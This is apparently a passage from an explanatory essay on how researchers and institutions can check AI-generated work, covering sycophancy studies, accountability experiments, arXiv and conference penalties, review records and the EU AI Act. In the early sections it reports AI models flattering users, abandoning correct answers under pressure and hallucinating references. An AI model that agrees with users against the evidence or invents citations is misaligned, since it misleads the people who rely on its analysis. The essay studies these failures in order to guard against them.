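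### How agreement affects the user

An agreeable model can also make people more certain that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gave 804 people stories about personal conflicts in which most outsiders thought the main character was in the wrong. Participants imagined being that character and read an AI reply that sided with either the character or the outsiders. Those whose reply sided with the character rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. When people discussed a conflict of their own with an AI, the difference was about one point. Judging a personal conflict is different from checking a statistical test, but a student who wants her result to be true may be just as pleased to hear that it is.

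*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), however, found no reliable difference between objective and sycophantic versions of an AI in how much they raised people's confidence. After discussing a topic with the AI, people became more confident by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. They rated the objective version lower on respect. So the evidence that flattery in particular raises confidence is mixed, but people may prefer the flattering model anyway.

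### Asking for evidence instead

Suppose the doctoral student asks the AI whether it is sure its test is right for her data. It might say yes and give the reason that 1,900 pupils is a large sample. She would then feel she had checked the analysis, although she would have learned nothing new about it. Or it might apologise and suggest a different test. But it might have apologised even if the first test was valid, so she still wouldn't know which one to use. If she asked again, it might go back to the first.

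She could instead write, "What does this test assume about how the data were collected? For each assumption, tell me which column of my file to look at and what I would see if it were false." This extends the question about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested by adding a request for where she can check them.

If the AI lists independence among the assumptions and points to the column of school names, she can sort the file by school. She will find that every pupil in each of the 40 schools has the same entry for the reading programme. This means whole schools adopted it, and she can look up the consequences in her methods textbook. What she finds in the file won't depend on how she words her question or how the AI responds to pressure. If the AI says only that the assumptions hold, she has nothing to check and should treat the analysis as unchecked. The AI might also leave out independence,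 so she should compare its list with the one in her textbook.

She should also avoid mentioning the answer she expects. In *Locating Sycophancy*, models that had already answered followed a user who wrote "I think the answer is X" in 61 to 100 per cent of cases. Pasting in another AI's argument is just as risky. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models several kinds of misleading suggestion, and a wrong justification written by another model did by far the most damage.

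It is also risky for the student to let the AI judge a source for a factual claim. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer, they corrected 67 to 76 per cent of their persistent errors on one set of trivia questions. When the sentence didn't contain the answer, they corrected at most 16 per cent, and in the worst case they abandoned 70 per cent of their right answers. A passage on the right topic can therefore mislead the AI if it doesn't answer the question, but the student can often see that the answer is missing by reading the passage.

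## Documenting the review and holding a named person responsible

Every check described so far depends on someone deciding to do it. The doctoral student's supervisor could ask her to sign a statement that she has verified her analysis, and journals could ask the same of authors. But she can sign without opening the data file, so a signature is useful only if expecting to sign makes her more likely to check the analysis first.

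### When having to answer for a decision helps

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students doing simulated flight tasks that they would be accountable for their work. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong directives.

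Professionals have been harder to influence. A similar intervention made no significant difference when Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tried it on professional pilots in 1998. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also described its results in terms of people who "perceived themselves as accountable". In a later experiment on choosing job applicants with AI, people checked more when they learned that the system could make errors, but not when they learned that they were responsible for the decision.

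In experiments, telling pilots that they are responsible adds little, possibly because they already know it. The evidence is also thin. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, not with automation.

That older research helps explain the mixed results. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

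The conditions matter because people can satisfy an audience in easier ways than thinking hard. They can agree with the audience if they know what it believes, or defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. *Do the Right Thing* found the first response among advertising staff in a simulated meeting, where accountability could lead them to emphasise information that their own constituencies would accept over the most accurate information.

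A statement that the student signs when she hands in her thesis meets few of these conditions. By then she has chosen the test, and she knows her supervisor hopes the reading programme works. The supervisor would do better to tell her, before she opens the AI, that a statistician from another department will ask how she chose the test.

Even then, holding a reviewer accountable doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps with mistakes caused by inattention, but not with those that require special training to avoid. It can also make people give weight to irrelevant details, because they want to show that they considered everything.

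The supervisor should ask how she reached her conclusion and also test whether it is right. In the study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who had to justify their methods shared knowledge more effectively. Those who had to answer for both their methods and their results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for methods alone.

In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy for working with an AI partner took longer to make decisions and did worse on their own part of the task, but their AI partners did better.

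Adding a second signature may not help either. Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment on whether a second crew member prevents automation bias. According to the published version, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people for correct answers gives them a more direct reason to check. In their third experiment, as in the first two, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI that was sometimes wrong. They randomly assigned 238 of the 450 participants to earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and to learn after each puzzle whether they were right. The others got no bonus and no feedback.

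| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle without AI: correct | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Opened the chat, AI right: followed it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Opened the chat, AI wrong: rejected it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| People who used the AI at least twice, AI right: correct | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| People who used the AI at least twice, AI wrong: correct | 26.8% | 40.6% |

Most safeguards tested so far made people more cautious about both right and wrong answers. The bonus and feedback more than doubled the override rate and made people slightly more likely to follow right answers. Even with them, people who used the AI at least twice were 44 percentage points less accurate when it was wrong than when it was right, compared with 50 points without them.

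People who review an AI's answers add accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. With the bonus and feedback, people corrected 37.1 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 7.8 per cent of its right ones. That ratio of 4.8 means they would improve on an AI that was right less than about 83 per cent of the time. Without the bonus and feedback, the figures were about 18 and 12.4 per cent, and that threshold fell to about 59 per cent. Either group would make an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time less accurate.

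Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The feedback may have mattered more, because it let people discover within a few puzzles that the AI was often wrong. A researcher rarely gets that kind of feedback. The student may wait a year for her examiners to find a mistake, or never hear about it if they miss it. The extra effort wasn't specific to checking AI, since people also did much better on the puzzle they solved without AI.

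### Penalties at arXiv and the conferences

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI wrote. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave examples such as hallucinated references and a leftover chatbot comment telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers.

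Maruccia (2026) explains that moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a ban, and that authors can appeal before it becomes final. Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them on arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies in some cases, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three such papers.

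Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge thousands of papers a year and answer appeals. But he said authors would have little reason to change if arXiv punished only a few.

How few bans are too few depends on how much a ban would harm the author. For the earlier list of 40 references, two hours of checking lowers the chance of leaving a false one from 55 to 4 per cent. If a ban would set the author back 100 hours of work, and avoiding one is her only reason to check, then checking is worth her time as long as at least 4 per cent of papers with a false reference lead to a ban. So even patchy enforcement could persuade someone who depends on arXiv to check. It would have less effect on a person who buys a single paper from a paper mill, a business that sells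 authorship, because he may never need arXiv again.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. According to Gault (2026), Dietterich blamed a relatively small share of authors for submitting large numbers of poor papers that take up the volunteer moderators' time.

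Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only for the person who uploads it, as The Insider (2026) reports. Five colleagues who take turns could therefore submit ten papers a month. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without it. The limit is meant to share out the moderators' time and doesn't require anyone to check a paper.

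Conferences punish authors by desk-rejecting their papers, which means turning them down without a full review. ICLR announced that for its 2026 conference it would do this to papers whose authors used language models extensively without saying so, and to papers with hallucinated references. It uses detection software only to choose which papers to examine, and acts only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use, and authors must also answer questions about it on the submission form.

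Authors can also lose their place at a conference after their paper is accepted. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after software flagged their references and people confirmed that some of the cited works didn't exist. The authors have to go through the normal resubmission process.

An explicit promise doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had its reviewers agree to rules on AI use, and 506 of them broke those rules, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). The conference rejected the 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

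The doctoral student's original analysis could pass under all of these rules. She could disclose that an AI wrote the code, delete any leftover comments and cite only real articles, and her paper would still treat pupils in the same school as independent. The rules target signs of carelessness that an outsider can see quickly, so authors may just learn to remove those signs. This would still improve references, because the easiest way to avoid a fake one is to look it up. For an analysis, disclosure mainly helps a reader decide where to start checking.

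### Co-authors who can't check everything

Every author on an arXiv paper takes responsibility for all of it. The economist James Miller objected that a cited work might be in a language one author can't read, or cover technical material only a co-author understands, according to Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026). ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) argues that it would be harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of authors because one of them included a hallucinated reference.

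Hardwig's argument about large physics collaborations is the philosophical basis for this objection. He held that someone can have good reason to believe a result because she has good reason to think a colleague has the evidence for it, even if she couldn't understand that evidence herself. A scientist who refused to rely on anything she hadn't checked would know far less and be no more rational.

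arXiv's rule requires less than Miller suggests, which partly answers the objection. An author who reads no Russian can still look up whether a Russian article exists, or ask the co-author who cited it for a copy. arXiv also makes exceptions. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that authors share responsibility only if they agreed to be listed, and that arXiv would not suspend a whole team of thousands but would ask the collaboration to find and discipline the person who posted the paper. A team of 30 may not qualify for that exception, though it is already too large for every author to check the paper.

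In a later paper, Hardwig added that trusting a colleague is reasonable only if she is honest, competent and careful, and knows the limits of her own knowledge. She doesn't meet this condition if she pastes in an AI's analysis without reading it. Her co-authors then believe the result because they think she has examined the evidence, but nobody has. They can't redo her work, but they can ask her who checked it and how.

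Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, objected that good papers can contain harmless copying mistakes and that the ban amounts to a permanent punishment. Sigurðsson's account of how authors return answers the second objection, at least for those who can get three papers through peer review. The first objection is stronger, because a leftover chatbot comment proves that nobody read that passage carefully but is weaker evidence about the data. Dietterich says arXiv then "can't trust anything in the paper". That is too harsh a judgement of the paper, but moderators don't have time to find out which parts are sound.

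### A record for one claim

A documented review lets co-authors see what somebody checked without repeating the check. The record below covers the student's original analysis, which she has tested on a made-up programme in randomly chosen schools.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pupils in schools with the reading programme scored significantly higher |
| Source | Raw test file for 40 schools; code written by a language model |
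| Check made | Gave a made-up programme to 20 schools chosen at random, 100 times |
| Expected if the test is valid | About 5 significant effects |
| Result | 41 significant effects; claim withdrawn until she reanalyses the data |
| Reviewer | The student's name and the date; her supervisor reran the check |
| Not checked | Whether the schools that adopted the programme already had better readers |

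The student should fill in the expected result before she runs the check, because afterwards it's easy to decide that 41 is acceptable. Her supervisor can rerun this check and see whether he gets a similar number, which he couldn't do if she had written only "Checked the statistics". The last row matters most if the claim later survives with a better model, because without that row a co-author might assume that someone had compared the schools' earlier scores.

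She doesn't need a record for every sentence. A claim deserves one if the thesis would have to change were it wrong.

Approving a claim should take as much writing as rejecting it. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* found that people correct AI less often when correcting takes more work.

As a related safeguard, ICLR requires reviewers for its 2027 conference to file an initial report on each paper, written without AI. The organisers can compare it with the final review, and a large mismatch counts as misrepresentation. The initial report shows what the reviewer thought without AI, much like an answer a student writes before opening the chatbot.

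None of these sources shows that keeping records makes people catch more errors. The accountability experiments varied whether people expected to explain themselves, and didn't compare reviewers who kept a record with reviewers who didn't. Studies of surgical checklists give some reason to doubt that records help. In 2009, eight hospitals reported that their death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after they introduced a safety checklist. But when researchers later examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where checklists had become compulsory, the death rate had fallen only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance. Those hospitals had reported using the checklists in the great majority of operations. Surgical checklists differ from review records, but people can fill in either one without doing the work it is meant to record.

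For now, the reason to keep records of a review is that they let a second person find out what the reviewer did. A supervisor has to test the reviewer to learn whether she catches errors.

### Estimating how many errors a reviewer missed

Suppose the supervisor plants 20 errors in a long AI-written literature review and keeps a list of them. The reviewer catches 12, along with nine real errors that he didn't know about. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find, she caught about 60 per cent of both, so the number of real errors is about

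9 / (12/20) = 15.

About six real errors therefore remain. The supervisor also has to remove the eight planted errors she missed.

Six is a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 36 to 81 per cent, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors. The true range is wider, because the number of real errors she found also depends partly on luck.

The larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people tend to plant errors they would recognise themselves. Suppose the reviewer finds nine real errors. If they catch 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones, there were 30 real errors and 21 remain. The supervisor can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that the same AI made in earlier work.

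He should also count each kind of error separately. Suppose he planted ten false references and ten faulty analyses, and the reviewer caught all the false references but only two of the faulty analyses. Suppose also that eight of the nine real errors she found were false references and one was a faulty analysis.

| | Planted | Caught | Real errors found | Estimated real errors | Estimated remaining |
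|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Analyses | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Both together | 20 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

Counting the analyses separately lowers the estimate from six remaining errors to four, but all four are in the analyses, where they probably do more harm. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one real error. Even so, the supervisor now knows to give the analyses to somebody else.

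If he'd rather not plant errors, he can have two people review the same text separately. Suppose one finds nine real errors, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten, or 60 per cent, which again suggests a total of 9/0.6 = 15. Together they found 13, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so hard that both reviewers miss them, or if both use the same AI to search, because their lists will then overlap more than they should.

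The reviewer should know that audits happen but not which texts contain planted errors. Afterwards, the supervisor should show her what she missed, since feedback was part of what helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

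High-risk uses in education include deciding who gets a place, assessing what students have learned and watching for cheating in tests. An AI that marks exams can therefore fall under Article 14. A general chatbot that a student uses to analyse her thesis data usually doesn't. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

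Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because Skitka's students knew their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. The Act goes further when an AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and in most such cases requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because crews working together did no better than individuals.

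In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence shows people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The policies may then make things worse, because officials can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater".

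Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public would have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm. A university could apply the first part to AI marking. The Greek teachers in Goulas's study corrected at most about half of a harsh AI mark on average, so having a teacher approve every mark would not be enough. The university would have to test its own teachers with planted wrong marks, or have them mark the work before seeing the AI's mark.

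Anyone who names a responsible person also has to consider what happens to her after a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators, who had misread the situation, took much of the blame.

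Someone should still sign, which is consistent with Elish's argument. If no one is responsible for the student's analysis, her co-authors have nobody to ask about it. But whoever assigns the responsibility should first check whether the person can do the job. Suppose a journal gives an editorial assistant two hours to confirm 300 references. At three minutes each, she can check 40 in that time, and all 300 would take 15 hours. If a false reference among the other 260 gets into print, the journal should be held responsible, even if her name is on the form.
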